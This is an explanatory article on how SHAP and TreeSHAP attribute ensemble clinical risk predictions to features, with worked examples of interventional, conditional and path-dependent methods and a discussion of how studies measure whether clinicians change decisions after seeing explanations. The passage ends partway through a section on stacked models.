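# Post-hoc explanations of ensemble models, and whether clinicians act on them

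## Ensemble predictions, explanations and how a change in decision is measured

Clinical risk models estimate the chance that a patient will die, deteriorate or develop a complication, using data the hospital has already recorded, such as age, blood results, blood pressure and diagnoses. Many are ensembles, which combine the outputs of several component models, sometimes hundreds, into one prediction. Nobody can follow hundreds of models, so developers often add an explanation. A clinician might open a patient's record and find a 34% risk of death in hospital with a bar chart beside it. The chart starts from an average risk of 10%. A high lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues) adds 15 percentage points, and the patient's age adds 9.

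One question is whether lactate and age really moved the model's prediction by the amounts shown in the chart. Another is whether seeing the chart changes the clinician's decision, preferably for the better. A misleading chart can be very persuasive, while an accurate one can have no effect on anyone. Mathematics and computer tests can help answer the first question, but only studies in which clinicians make decisions can answer the second.

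### Kinds of ensemble

Ensemble models are usually built from decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the patient (is lactate above 4? is age above 75?) that ends in a predicted risk.

The simplest way to combine models is to average their predictions. If a logistic regression puts a patient's risk at 20% and a neural network puts it at 30%, the averaged model predicts 25%. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, draws many random samples of the training patients with replacement, so some patients appear several times in a sample and others not at all. It then trains a decision tree on each sample and averages the trees' predictions. A random forest does the same but chooses each split in a tree from a small random subset of the features, which makes the trees less alike and their errors more likely to cancel.

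Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. The trees are usually small, and each shifts the total only slightly. In a risk model the sum is normally in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of the event), which the software then converts to a probability.

Stacking trains a further model, the meta-model, to combine the predictions of several base models, such as a random forest, a boosted model and a logistic regression. The meta-model learns the combination that best fits past patients, preferably patients whom the developers did not use to train the base models. Inputs such as lactate and age usually affect the meta-model only through the base models' predictions.

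A clinician can read a single small tree. If it is four questions deep, four answers lead to the predicted risk, and the clinician can check each one against the notes. Five hundred such trees require 2,000 answers for the same patient. Lactate may appear in most of the trees at different cut-offs, raising the risk in one and lowering it in another depending on the answers above it. In a boosted model, a single tree does not predict the risk itself. Tree 212, for example, predicts a correction to the sum of the previous 211. A clinician could inspect any of these numbers, but there are too many to follow. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about tree ensembles and deep networks, which involve too many operations for anyone to work out a feature's role from the model's parameters.

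### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, according to Lundberg and Lee (2017), whose paper *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* introduced SHAP, the most common method in this field. In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) class linear models and single trees as readable by design. They class random forests and boosting as black boxes, but note that these models can provide a rough measure of how much each feature contributes.

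A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction, computed after training by a separate procedure that leaves the model unchanged. Developers can therefore keep an ensemble and any accuracy it gained over a simpler model. But the explanation is a second calculation with its own assumptions, so a bar chart explaining five hundred trees can misrepresent them. This can't happen with a single four-question tree, because the tree is its own explanation.

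Some post-hoc methods are model-agnostic. They use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model, including a stack. Others use the internal structure of one type of model. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across a whole dataset, while a local one concerns a single prediction. The bar chart at the bedside is local, and each bar is an attribution, a number for how much credit one feature gets for the prediction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple weighted model, usually linear, to the complex model's outputs near one case and uses the coefficients as attributions.

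Even for a linear model, a feature's attribution depends on the baseline value it is compared with. Suppose that each year of age adds half a point of risk. Multiplying the coefficient by the value attributes 35 points to a 70-year-old's age, but Chen and colleagues observe that this implicitly compares the patient with someone aged zero, a newborn. Compared with an average age of 60, the same patient's age contributes 5 points. Both figures are correct for the same model, so a clinician reading a chart that omits the baseline has to guess which comparison was made.

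### The Shapley value

SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a family of methods that take their rule for sharing credit from game theory. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described his "value" as what a player can expect to add to a coalition formed at random. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Let the employees arrive one at a time, note how far the profit rises when a given person joins those already there, and average that rise over all possible orders of arrival. In symbols:

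$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

- $D$ is the set of all players and $|D|$ is their number.
- $i$ is the player whose share is in question, and $\phi_i(v)$ is that share.
- $S$ is any group of players without $i$, the empty group included, and $|S|$ is its size. The sum runs over all such groups; $D \setminus \{i\}$ means everyone except $i$.
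- $v(S)$ is the payoff that the group $S$ achieves, and $v(S \cup \{i\})$ is the payoff once $i$ has joined. The difference is $i$'s marginal contribution to that group.
- The exclamation mark is the factorial ($3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1$, and $0! = 1$). The fraction is the share of all orders of arrival in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$: they can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, the players after $i$ in $(|D|-|S|-1)!$ orders, and everybody together in $|D|!$.

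For a prediction, the players are the patient's features. A tree ensemble normally needs a value for every feature, so "absent" has to be defined. SHAP defines $v(S)$ as the model's average prediction when the features in $S$ have this patient's values and the absent features take their values from a set of patients called the reference data.

The chart in the opening example is computed from four such averages. The prediction is 10% when neither feature is known, 22% with lactate alone, 16% with age alone, and 34% with both. Lactate adds 12 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes after age, so its Shapley value is the average, 15. Age adds 6 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes after lactate, so its value is 9. Together, the two features raise the predicted risk by 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The method splits those 6 points evenly between the features,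 so the bars don't show the interaction.

Each extra feature doubles the number of groups to evaluate, from four with two features to about a million with twenty. Practical versions therefore sample some of the orders or, for trees, use an algorithm that exploits their structure.

The appeal of the rule lies in four properties. *Shapley-like values without symmetry* (2018) sets out the classical theorem that exactly one way of sharing the payoff has all of them:

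- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, where $\emptyset$ is the empty group. In the example, 15 + 9 = 34 − 10.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group receives zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two, $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

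Additivity is the property that matters most for ensembles. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) states it as linearity, which also covers multiplying a game by a constant. A forest of 500 trees sums their predictions and divides by 500, so a feature's attribution in the forest is the average of its attributions in the single trees. Attributions also add across trees in boosting on the log-odds scale, but not once the software converts the sum to a probability. In a stack, the base models' attributions combine this way only if the meta-model is a plain weighted sum.

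These guarantees apply to the game, which the method's developers chose. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) show that this choice can change the explanation, using a toy model that recommends applicants for a removal firm based only on whether they are male. For a man who is a good lifter, the original formulation of SHAP assigns 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting ability, although the model doesn't use lifting ability. That formulation fills in unknown features from people who share the known ones. Every good lifter in the example data is male, so adding lifting ability raises the expected prediction from 0.9 to 1, which means lifting ability is not a null player in this game. Filling in unknown features without regard to the known ones assigns 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting ability. Clinical features are heavily correlated (kidney tests with each other, age with most diagnoses),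 so the same ambiguity can arise in a hospital model.

An attribution also does not show what treatment would do. Chen and colleagues interpret the version that ignores those overlaps as describing the effect of changing the model's input, not of changing the patient. An attribution of fifteen points to lactate does not mean that lowering lactate would reduce the patient's risk by fifteen points.

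### Separating the explanation from the prediction

A study of whether explanations affect decisions needs three conditions: clinicians working without AI, clinicians who see the model's prediction, and clinicians who see the prediction with its explanation. Only the difference between the second and third conditions measures the effect of the explanation. Suppose clinicians get 70% of cases right unaided, 80% with the prediction, and 81% with the prediction and a bar chart explaining it. A study that compared only the first and third conditions would report that explainable AI raised accuracy by 11 points, even though the prediction alone accounted for 10 of them.

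In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used these three conditions as successive stages of a study of ultrasound images. Their model was a neural network, not an ensemble, and its explanations consisted of similar image parts. If everyone passes through the stages in the same order, participants get more practice as well as more information, so a small gain at the last stage could come from either. Randomising people to conditions, or shuffling the order, removes that doubt but requires more participants or a more complicated schedule.

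Many experiments also ask for two answers to the same case. The participant reads a vignette (a written patient case), commits to a decision, sees the advice and may then revise the decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It is common because most measures of reliance need a first answer for comparison. The design is somewhat artificial, since a clinician on a ward may see the score before forming a view. Participants who have just committed to an answer may also defend it.

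### Measures of influence

When the decision is a quantity, such as a drug dose, the simplest measure is the shift, which is either how much participants change the dose after seeing the advice or how much the average dose differs between groups shown different displays. When the decision is a choice, researchers report switched decisions, the share of cases in which participants change their first answer after seeing the advice. Some also report agreement, the share of final decisions that match the model's.

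Shifts are hard to compare across cases, since a clinician whose first estimate is already close to the advice has little room to move. Weight of advice corrects for this by dividing the movement by the distance available:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If a clinician first estimates 2, receives advice of 6 and settles on 4, the weight of advice is 0.5, because the estimate moved half the distance to the advice. The weight would be 0 if the clinician stayed at 2 and 1 if they moved to 6.

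| Final estimate (initial 2, advice 6) | Weight of advice | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | moved away from the advice |
| 2 | 0 | ignored the advice |
| 4 | 0.5 | met it halfway |
| 6 | 1 | adopted it |
| 7 | 1.25 | overshot it |

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. For example, a change from 5.9 to 6.5 against advice of 6 gives a weight of 6. Nicolson and colleagues excluded cases in which the first estimate was within a week of the model's for a related reason: the participant and the model already agreed.

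A weight of 0.5 can be a good or bad result, depending on whether the right answer was 5 or 2. Shifts, switches and agreement also don't measure whether a decision improved. Accuracy does, but it requires a correct answer to score against, such as a later outcome or an expert panel's verdict, and for many treatment decisions reasonable doctors disagree about what the correct answer is. Without such a standard, a study can report that an explanation changed clinicians' decisions, but not whether it improved them. Raees and Papangelis note that accuracy also has a limitation, because a final decision may be correct for reasons unrelated to the advice.

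### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually record with a questionnaire, whereas reliance is a behaviour, observed in what people do with the advice. Nicolson and colleagues hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists other influences on reliance, such as the wish to save time or reduce workload. A clinician may distrust a model but follow it at the end of a long shift, or may praise its explanations and prescribe exactly as before. Survey results about trust are therefore weak evidence about decisions. Many papers call weight of advice a measure of trust, although it records behaviour.

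Reliance on a model is appropriate only when the model is better than the clinician. Relying on it when it is worse is over-reliance, and not relying on it when it is better is under-reliance. Nicolson and colleagues apply these definitions to numerical estimates. They count a participant as relying on the model if the participant's final estimate is closer to the model's than their first estimate was, and they count the model as better if its error was smaller than that of the participant's first estimate.

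For the clinician who went from 2 to 4 on advice of 6, moving was appropriate if the truth was 5, because the model was off by 1 and the clinician's first estimate by 3. Staying at 2 would have been under-reliance. If the truth was 3, the model was off by 3 and the first estimate by 1, so the same move counts as over-reliance. The definition depends on whether the model was closer to the truth than the first estimate, so a move can count as over-reliance even when it makes the answer more accurate. If the truth was 3.5, for example, the model was off by 2.5 and the first estimate by 1.5, but the final answer of 4 was off by only 0.5.

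Researchers have not settled on one definition for yes-or-no decisions. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a traditional scheme, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when a clinician had already made the same mistake unaided and the model changed nothing. Another ten use a scheme from 2023 that excludes such cases and scores only those in which either the person or the model, but not both, was right at the start. It measures how often people with a wrong first answer switch to correct advice, and how often people with a right first answer keep it despite wrong advice. The remaining two studies classify the technology's influence as beneficial or detrimental.

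Over-reliance rates from different papers may therefore count different events. Almost all of these measures come from experiments on lay people (20 of the 22 studies). A study cannot test whether an explanation helps people catch a model's mistakes if the model is always right.

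## Dividing a prediction among the inputs of a tree ensemble

Exact Shapley values for a hospital model with 300 features would require more group averages than any computer could calculate. Tree ensembles avoid this problem because each tree is fairly small and the ensemble only adds or averages the trees' outputs. Two trees are enough to show the calculation.

Suppose a boosted model has two trees and two features, high lactate and low blood pressure, each recorded as present or absent. The shock tree, so named because the two features together suggest shock, outputs 0.8 if the patient has both and 0 otherwise. The lactate tree outputs 0.4 if lactate is high and 0 otherwise. A boosted model adds its trees' outputs, so a patient with both features scores 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.20.

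Among the reference patients, 40% have neither feature, 10% have only high lactate, 10% have only low blood pressure and 40% have both. The average output over these patients is 0.32 for the shock tree and 0.20 for the lactate tree, so the baseline is 0.52. An explanation has to divide the remaining 0.68 between lactate and blood pressure.

### One tree at a time

Additivity allows software to explain each tree separately and add up the results. The shock tree's output for this patient is 0.48 above its average. The two features have the same role in that tree and are equally common, so each receives 0.24. The lactate tree's output is 0.20 above its average, and all of that goes to lactate. The totals are 0.44 for lactate and 0.24 for blood pressure. A random forest made of the same two trees would average their outputs instead of adding them, so its prediction would be 0.60 and the attributions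 would halve to 0.22 and 0.12. (All these figures assume that the software fills in an unknown feature from randomly chosen reference patients. Other assumptions give other figures.)

Explaining one tree takes much less computation than explaining the whole model because a tree usually leaves out many of the features. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) proves that dropping every feature that never changes the output leaves the Shapley values of the rest unchanged. A tree that uses seven features therefore has 128 groups of features to evaluate, however many features the hospital records.

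Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, counted the features per tree in models from three widely used boosting libraries. On a dataset with 81 features, the trees of a 300-tree CatBoost model used 7.5 different features on average. The trees of an XGBoost model of the same size averaged 25, which still means about 33 million groups of features per tree. But those trees were only six splits deep, so a route from the top of a tree to a leaf (an end point, which holds an output value) could involve at most six features. The fast algorithm for trees takes advantage of these short routes.

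Additivity also has a drawback, according to *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026). A model with 20 features has about a million groups of features but only 20 attributions, so models that behave very differently can have identical attributions. The paper proves that when a model has more than three features, any attribution method that is additive in this way has some pairs of feature sets for which it is no better than chance at showing which set raises the prediction more. The proof doesn't show that such pairs are common.

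### How TreeSHAP works

Before 2018, software that explained single predictions from trees often used a shortcut called the Saabas method. It follows the patient's route down the tree and credits each split's feature with the change in average output at that split. The method considers features only in the order in which the tree uses them.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows that the Saabas method can give an input less credit when the model relies on it more. The paper's first model outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 whenever there is a cough, and its tree splits on cough first instead of fever. For a patient with both symptoms, cough's credit under the Saabas method falls from 40 in the first model to 25 in the second. Under Shapley values, which average over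 all orders of the inputs, it rises from 30 to 35.

The same paper introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes Shapley values for trees without listing every group of features. The slow version, which is easier to understand, treats one group of features as known and works down from the top of the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the patient's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who went that way. The weighted sum of the leaf values is the average output for that group. Repeating this for every group gives all the averages used in the Shapley formula.

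TreeSHAP visits each leaf once and deals with all the groups together:

1. On the way down, it records two numbers for each feature on the route. One is the fraction $z$ of the patient that continues towards this leaf if the feature is unknown. The other is $o$, the fraction that continues if the feature is known, which is 1 if the patient's value fits the route and 0 if it doesn't.
2. It also keeps a running total of how much of the patient arrives, with a separate total for each group size, because the Shapley formula weights groups by size. A step named EXTEND updates these totals at every split.
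3. At the leaf, a step named UNWIND removes one feature from the totals. What remains is $w$, the weighted average fraction that the other features on the route let through.
4. The leaf, whose value is $u$, then adds $w\,(o - z)\,u$ to the removed feature's attribution. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for each feature on the route.

If a route splits on the same feature twice, UNWIND also removes the earlier entry before EXTEND adds the new one. After the last leaf, the algorithm moves on to the next tree and keeps adding to each feature's total.

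The shock tree's only leaf with a value above zero is the one for patients with both high lactate and low blood pressure, where $u$ is 0.8. If the tree splits on lactate first, $z$ is 0.5 for lactate, because half the training patients have high lactate, and 0.8 for blood pressure, because 80% of those patients also have low blood pressure. The patient has both features, so $o$ is 1 for each.

To find lactate's share, UNWIND removes lactate and leaves blood pressure, which lets through 0.8 of the patient when unknown and all of the patient when known. The average of these, $w$, is 0.9, so lactate receives 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.36. For blood pressure, $w$ is the average of 0.5 and 1, or 0.75, so it receives 0.75 × (1 − 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.12. The two shares add up to 0.48, as they should, but random filling-in gave 0.24 each. The difference comes entirely from how the two methods treat unknown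 features.

TreeSHAP is much faster than brute-force enumeration because its running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and $M$ features in total, brute-force enumeration takes time proportional to $T L M 2^M$. TreeSHAP takes time proportional to $T L D^2$, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest tree, because each leaf has at most $D$ features above it and each call to UNWIND takes at most $D$ steps. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, trained on 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

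Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) applied the method to medical data in a longer paper, *Explainable AI for Trees*. One of their models used 333 features and 2,300 trees of depth at most 5 to predict which patients with chronic kidney disease would reach kidney failure within four years. For this model, $T L D^2$ is under two million, while $2^{333}$ has 101 digits. They estimated that general-purpose sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain the kidney dataset with little random error.

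Speed is now a concern mainly for companies that explain predictions in bulk, not for a hospital that explains one patient's score at a time. Yang (2021), in *Fast TreeSHAP*, reports that explaining 20 million predictions from a forest of 400 deep trees can take 15 hours on a 100-core server, and offers versions that run 1.5 to 3 times faster.

TreeSHAP can also separate interactions from the effects of individual features. With unknown features filled in at random, high lactate alone adds 0.28 to the example patient's baseline and low blood pressure alone adds 0.08. The other 0.32 appears only when both are present. Lundberg and colleagues used these interaction values on a model of deaths in the US population and found that the same blood pressure reading raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones. An ordinary bar chart has a single bar for blood pressure, so it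 can't show whether a large bar reflects the reading or the patient's age.

### Three ways to treat an unknown feature

The attributions that Lundberg and colleagues call exact are exact Shapley values only under a particular definition of an "unknown" input, and software for trees offers more than one such definition.

**Interventional** treatment draws the unknown features from reference patients and ignores the known ones. Researchers also call it marginal. The software can compare the patient with one reference patient at a time and average the results. At each split it checks whether the two people would go the same way, and it explores both branches only where they differ. In the example, the comparisons come out like this:

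| Reference patient has | Share of patients | Difference to explain | Credit to lactate | Credit to blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither feature | 40% | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| only high lactate | 10% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| only low blood pressure | 10% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| both features | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Laberge and Pequignot describe such attributions as answers to contrastive questions, such as why a model gives one person a higher risk of stroke than another. The attributions therefore depend heavily on who the other person is. If the developers had taken their reference data from a unit where every patient has both features, the example patient would have no bars.

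The running time is proportional to $T R L$, where $R$ is the number of reference patients. The SHAP library's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 reference patients. Filom and colleagues point out that small samples make the estimates noisy, since the mean squared error falls only in inverse proportion to the sample size.

The main objection to interventional treatment is that it creates implausible patients. When only lactate is known, half the filled-in patients in the example have normal blood pressure, but only a fifth of real reference patients with high lactate do. With more features, the combinations can become impossible. Lundberg and colleagues mention a record that lists anaemia but has a normal haematocrit (the share of the blood that consists of red cells). A model's output for such a record may be arbitrary, because the training data included no patients like that. Li and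 colleagues cite work arguing that this makes the explanations unreliable and open to manipulation.

**Conditional** treatment draws the unknown features only from patients who share the known ones. If lactate is high, blood pressure is low with probability 80%, and if blood pressure is low, lactate is high with the same probability. The attributions become 0.38 for lactate and 0.30 for blood pressure. The filled-in patients are now realistic, but 0.06 of blood pressure's attribution comes from the lactate tree, which never uses blood pressure. Learning that a patient's blood pressure is low makes high lactate more likely, which raises the lactate tree's expected output from 0.20 to 0.32. The Shapley formula gives blood pressure half of that rise.

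Merrick and Taly demonstrated this effect with their removal firm example. Whether it is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. Filom and colleagues describe conditional attributions as true to the data and interventional ones as true to the model. A clinician who wants to know which findings carry information about the score could reasonably prefer the conditional version, but it would mislead someone checking which entries the model uses.

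Conditional attributions are also much harder to compute. The software can count the reference patients with matching values when there are only two yes-or-no features, but with 300 measurements there may be no reference patient who shares even ten of this patient's exact values. Developers then have to build another model of how the features vary together, and that model's errors affect the explanation.

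**Path-dependent** treatment follows the training counts stored in the tree, as in the steps above. It needs no reference data and runs very quickly. Its developers meant it to approximate the conditional version. However, as *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out, the calculation implicitly assumes that the feature at a split is independent of the others, which is rarely true of clinical data.

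The table below gives the model's average output for each group of known features, followed by the resulting attributions. The last two columns use the same shock tree with its splits in a different order.

| | Interventional | Conditional | Path-dependent, lactate split first | Path-dependent, blood pressure split first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Only lactate known | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
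| Only blood pressure known | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Both known | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| **Credit to lactate** | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| **Credit to blood pressure** | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

### The same function with different explanations

The shock tree outputs 0.8 for patients with both features and 0 for everyone else, whichever feature it splits on first. But the order of the splits changes how path-dependent treatment divides the credit. Lactate gets almost five times as much credit as blood pressure with one order and slightly less than blood pressure with the other, so the top bar on the chart changes.

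This happens because the tree's counts at each split cover only the patients who reach it. If lactate is at the top, the counts for blood pressure below it cover only patients with high lactate, and the 80% of them who have low blood pressure give the conditional figure. The count at the top covers all patients, of whom 50% have high lactate. This is the interventional figure, because it stays at 50% even when blood pressure is known. Path-dependent treatment therefore mixes the two kinds of figure, and the order of the splits determines which feature gets which.

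Filom and colleagues, who worked at an American lender, proved that this can happen even when the training procedure gives almost no basis for choosing one tree over the other. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision, so which feature ranks first has legal consequences for the lender.

The example has two features that range from −1 to 1. The output is 2.03 whenever the second feature is negative. When the second feature is positive, the output is 1 if the first feature is negative and 2 if it is positive. One tree splits on the second feature at the top and the other splits on the first, but both compute this function exactly. The proportions of data in each region are set so that the two top splits score almost equally on the measures training algorithms use to select splits. An algorithm could easily have produced either tree.

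In the region where the output is 1, which holds 27% of the data, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the two features in opposite orders for the two trees. With the paper's numbers, the attributions to the first and second features are about −0.49 and −0.25 for one tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 for the other. Interventional attributions are about −0.40 and −0.35 for both trees, because they depend only on the function's inputs and outputs. The paper also shows that path-dependent values do not in general approach either the interventional or the conditional values as the training set grows.

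*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees that make identical predictions, but in which the same feature has a positive attribution in one and a negative attribution in the other. On a clinical chart, the same finding would appear to raise the risk with one tree and lower it with the other.

Both pairs of trees are constructed examples, so the 27% does not estimate how often charts in hospitals would change. A real ensemble has hundreds of trees with different split orders, and some discrepancies may cancel. If half the shock trees split on lactate first and half on blood pressure, the average attributions are 0.44 and 0.24, the same as the interventional ones. That exact match depends on the symmetry of the example, though, and boosting does not balance the order of splits.

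Researchers still disagree about which version to use. Li and colleagues chose the path-dependent version in 2026 as a convenient approximation to the conditional one, because of the objections to implausible patients. The interventional version seems easier to defend if an explanation is supposed to describe what the model does, because it gives nothing to unused features and does not change when someone rearranges a tree. Its results depend on the reference patients, but a chart can include a description of them. Few readers could make sense of a note saying that path-dependent results depend on split order.

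Developers can make this choice by accident. According to the SHAP library's documentation, it uses interventional treatment if the developer supplies reference data and path-dependent treatment if not. Two hospitals could therefore run the same model through the same library and show different bars for the same patient. Reporting only that a study "used SHAP" doesn't give readers enough information to reproduce its charts.

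### Log-odds and percentage points

The example's prediction of 1.20 can't be a probability. It is a log-odds, the scale on which developers usually explain boosted classifiers. The SHAP documentation states that the default output for a yes-or-no model in XGBoost is in log-odds. The software converts a log-odds $s$ to a probability with

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. The baseline of 0.52 becomes a probability of about 0.63, and the prediction of 1.20 becomes about 0.77. The bars for lactate and blood pressure are 0.44 and 0.24 long, but together they represent a rise of 14 percentage points. A reader who took them for percentages would expect a rise of 68.

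Log-odds bars of the same length can represent different changes in risk, depending on the risk before the contribution is added. A lactate bar of 0.44, for example, multiplies the odds by about 1.55, which raises a risk of 50% to 61% but a risk of 2% only to about 3%.

Developers who want bars in percentage points must repeat the calculation on the probability scale. In the example, using the interventional method, the average predicted probability is 61.7%, lactate adds 10.0 points, and blood pressure adds 5.1, giving the patient a risk of 76.9% (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). The average differs slightly from the 63% above because that figure was calculated by averaging log-odds and then converting the result to a probability, while this one averages the probabilities directly.

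The tree-by-tree shortcut doesn't work for probabilities. The lactate tree adds 0.4 to the log-odds of every patient with high lactate, but its effect on the probability depends on what the other trees have already contributed. Lundberg and colleagues say there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for the conversion from log-odds to probability, so they use an approximation that works through the reference patients one by one. The SHAP library therefore explains probabilities only with its interventional method, which needs reference data. A developer who supplies none can't get bars in percentage points from TreeSHAP.

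Log-odds bars are a reasonable choice for someone checking the model, since they match the way it combines its trees. They are less suitable for a clinician who thinks in percentages, and a chart that prints "34% risk" above log-odds bars mixes two scales. Human studies therefore need to report the scale of their charts as well as the method.

### Numerical errors in a faster version

TreeSHAP's running time grows with the square of the trees' depth, while that of Linear TreeShap, a 2022 version, grows only in proportion to depth. Linear TreeShap stores the totals for the different group sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial, so it can combine many leaves before doing the slow part of the calculation. In exact arithmetic, it produces the same attributions as path-dependent TreeSHAP.

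Computers normally round each number to about 16 significant digits, and some calculations magnify the rounding errors. Li and colleagues compared Linear TreeShap with TreeGrad-Shap, their own equally fast algorithm, and found that Linear TreeShap's errors could be as much as $10^{15}$ times as large. They trace the problem to a Vandermonde matrix, a table of successive powers of a set of numbers. The matrix is ill-conditioned, so tiny errors in the numbers going in can become large errors in the result. Replacing it with a better-conditioned matrix reduced the errors, although in deep trees some values then became too small for the computer to represent.

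The figure of $10^{15}$ is a worst-case ratio between two errors. If TreeGrad-Shap is accurate to the sixteenth digit, an error $10^{15}$ times larger would reach the first digit and could easily reorder the bars. A smaller ratio might have no visible effect. Shallow trees are probably at less risk because their polynomials are shorter. The boosted models that Lundberg and colleagues trained to predict kidney failure and mortality were only four or five splits deep.

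The finding concerns Linear TreeShap, not the original TreeSHAP, but it shows that a program can print inaccurate numbers even when its formula has been proved exact. As a partial safeguard, the SHAP library can check that a patient's attributions and the baseline add up to the model's output. This check would expose many numerical failures, but not one that moved credit from lactate to blood pressure.

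### Attributions and causes

Even a numerically perfect attribution describes the model, not the cause of the patient's illness, as the two-tree example shows. Suppose the developers retrain the model and the lactate tree becomes a blood pressure tree, which outputs 0.4 if blood pressure is low. The two features usually occur together, so the new model gives the same prediction for 80% of the reference patients, including everyone who has both features. The example patient's illness is unchanged and the score is still 1.20, but the interventional attributions have swapped, to 0.24 for lactate and 0.44 for blood pressure.

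The word "interventional" can be confusing here. The SHAP documentation says that this approach breaks the links between features according to the rules of causal inference, but as Chen and colleagues point out, the intervention is on the model's input, not on the patient.

A model can also use features that have no role in the outcome. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, and gradually made the relationship with body mass index more curved. A linear model, which cannot fit a curve, began to give weight to irrelevant features to compensate, even where it was as accurate as a boosted model. Lundberg and colleagues use this result to argue for trees, but it is also a warning about explanations in general. A faithful explanation of that linear model would credit the irrelevant features, and the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

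In another experiment, the same team predicted how long surgical procedures would take, then deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. They computed attributions for the model's error instead of its prediction, and the attribution for one of the rooms changed visibly at the swap, although the surgery itself had not changed. Attributions are therefore useful for finding faults in a data system, but they can also reflect how hospital staff or software recorded something.

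Treatment causes a similar difficulty. Suppose a doctor gives the example patient a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and the reading returns to normal. The shock tree's output drops to 0 and the patient's score falls from 1.20 to 0.40, which lowers the predicted risk from 77% to 60%. The patient may be no better, since the drug can correct the reading without treating the infection or bleeding that lowered it. To find out whether raising the pressure improves survival, researchers would have to compare treated and untreated patients, ideally in a randomised trial.

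## Dividing credit through a stack and among its component models

Explaining the parts separately and adding up the results works for boosting and random forests, but not for every stack, because a meta-model may learn to combine its base models nonlinearly. A developer who has stacked a random forest, a neural network and a logistic regression may also want to know how much each one contributed to a score, whereas few people want to know this about the individual trees in a boosted model.

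### Three questions about credit

Suppose a stack gives a patient a 34% risk of death. A clinician may want to know which of the patient's features led to that figure, and a developer may want to know which base models did. A manager deciding whether to keep running all the base models needs to know which of them make predictions more accurate over many patients. Each answer can take the form of a bar chart of contributions, so readers can easily mistake one for another. Shapley values can answer all three questions, but with different players and payoffs:

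| Question | Players | Payoff | Requires known outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features drove this prediction? | The patient's features | The stack's output for this patient | No |
| Which base models drove this prediction? | The base models' outputs | The stack's output for this patient | No |
| Which base models improve accuracy? | The base models | Correctness, averaged over many patients | Yes |

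A base model can receive a large share of the credit for a stack's predictions and still be inaccurate. If it predicts very high risks for patients who go on to survive, it may strongly influence the stack's predictions and make them less accurate.

### When the meta-model is a weighted sum

The simplest stack has two base models and a meta-model that adds their outputs with fixed weights, 0.7 for model 1 and 0.3 for model 2. For one patient, model 1 credits feature A with +0.20 and feature B with +0.10. Model 2 credits A with −0.05 and B with +0.15. Linearity means that each attribution only has to be multiplied by its model's weight:

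| | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.140 | 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.070 | 0.210 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 × (−0.05) = −0.015 | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 | 0.030 |
| Total for the feature | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.240 |

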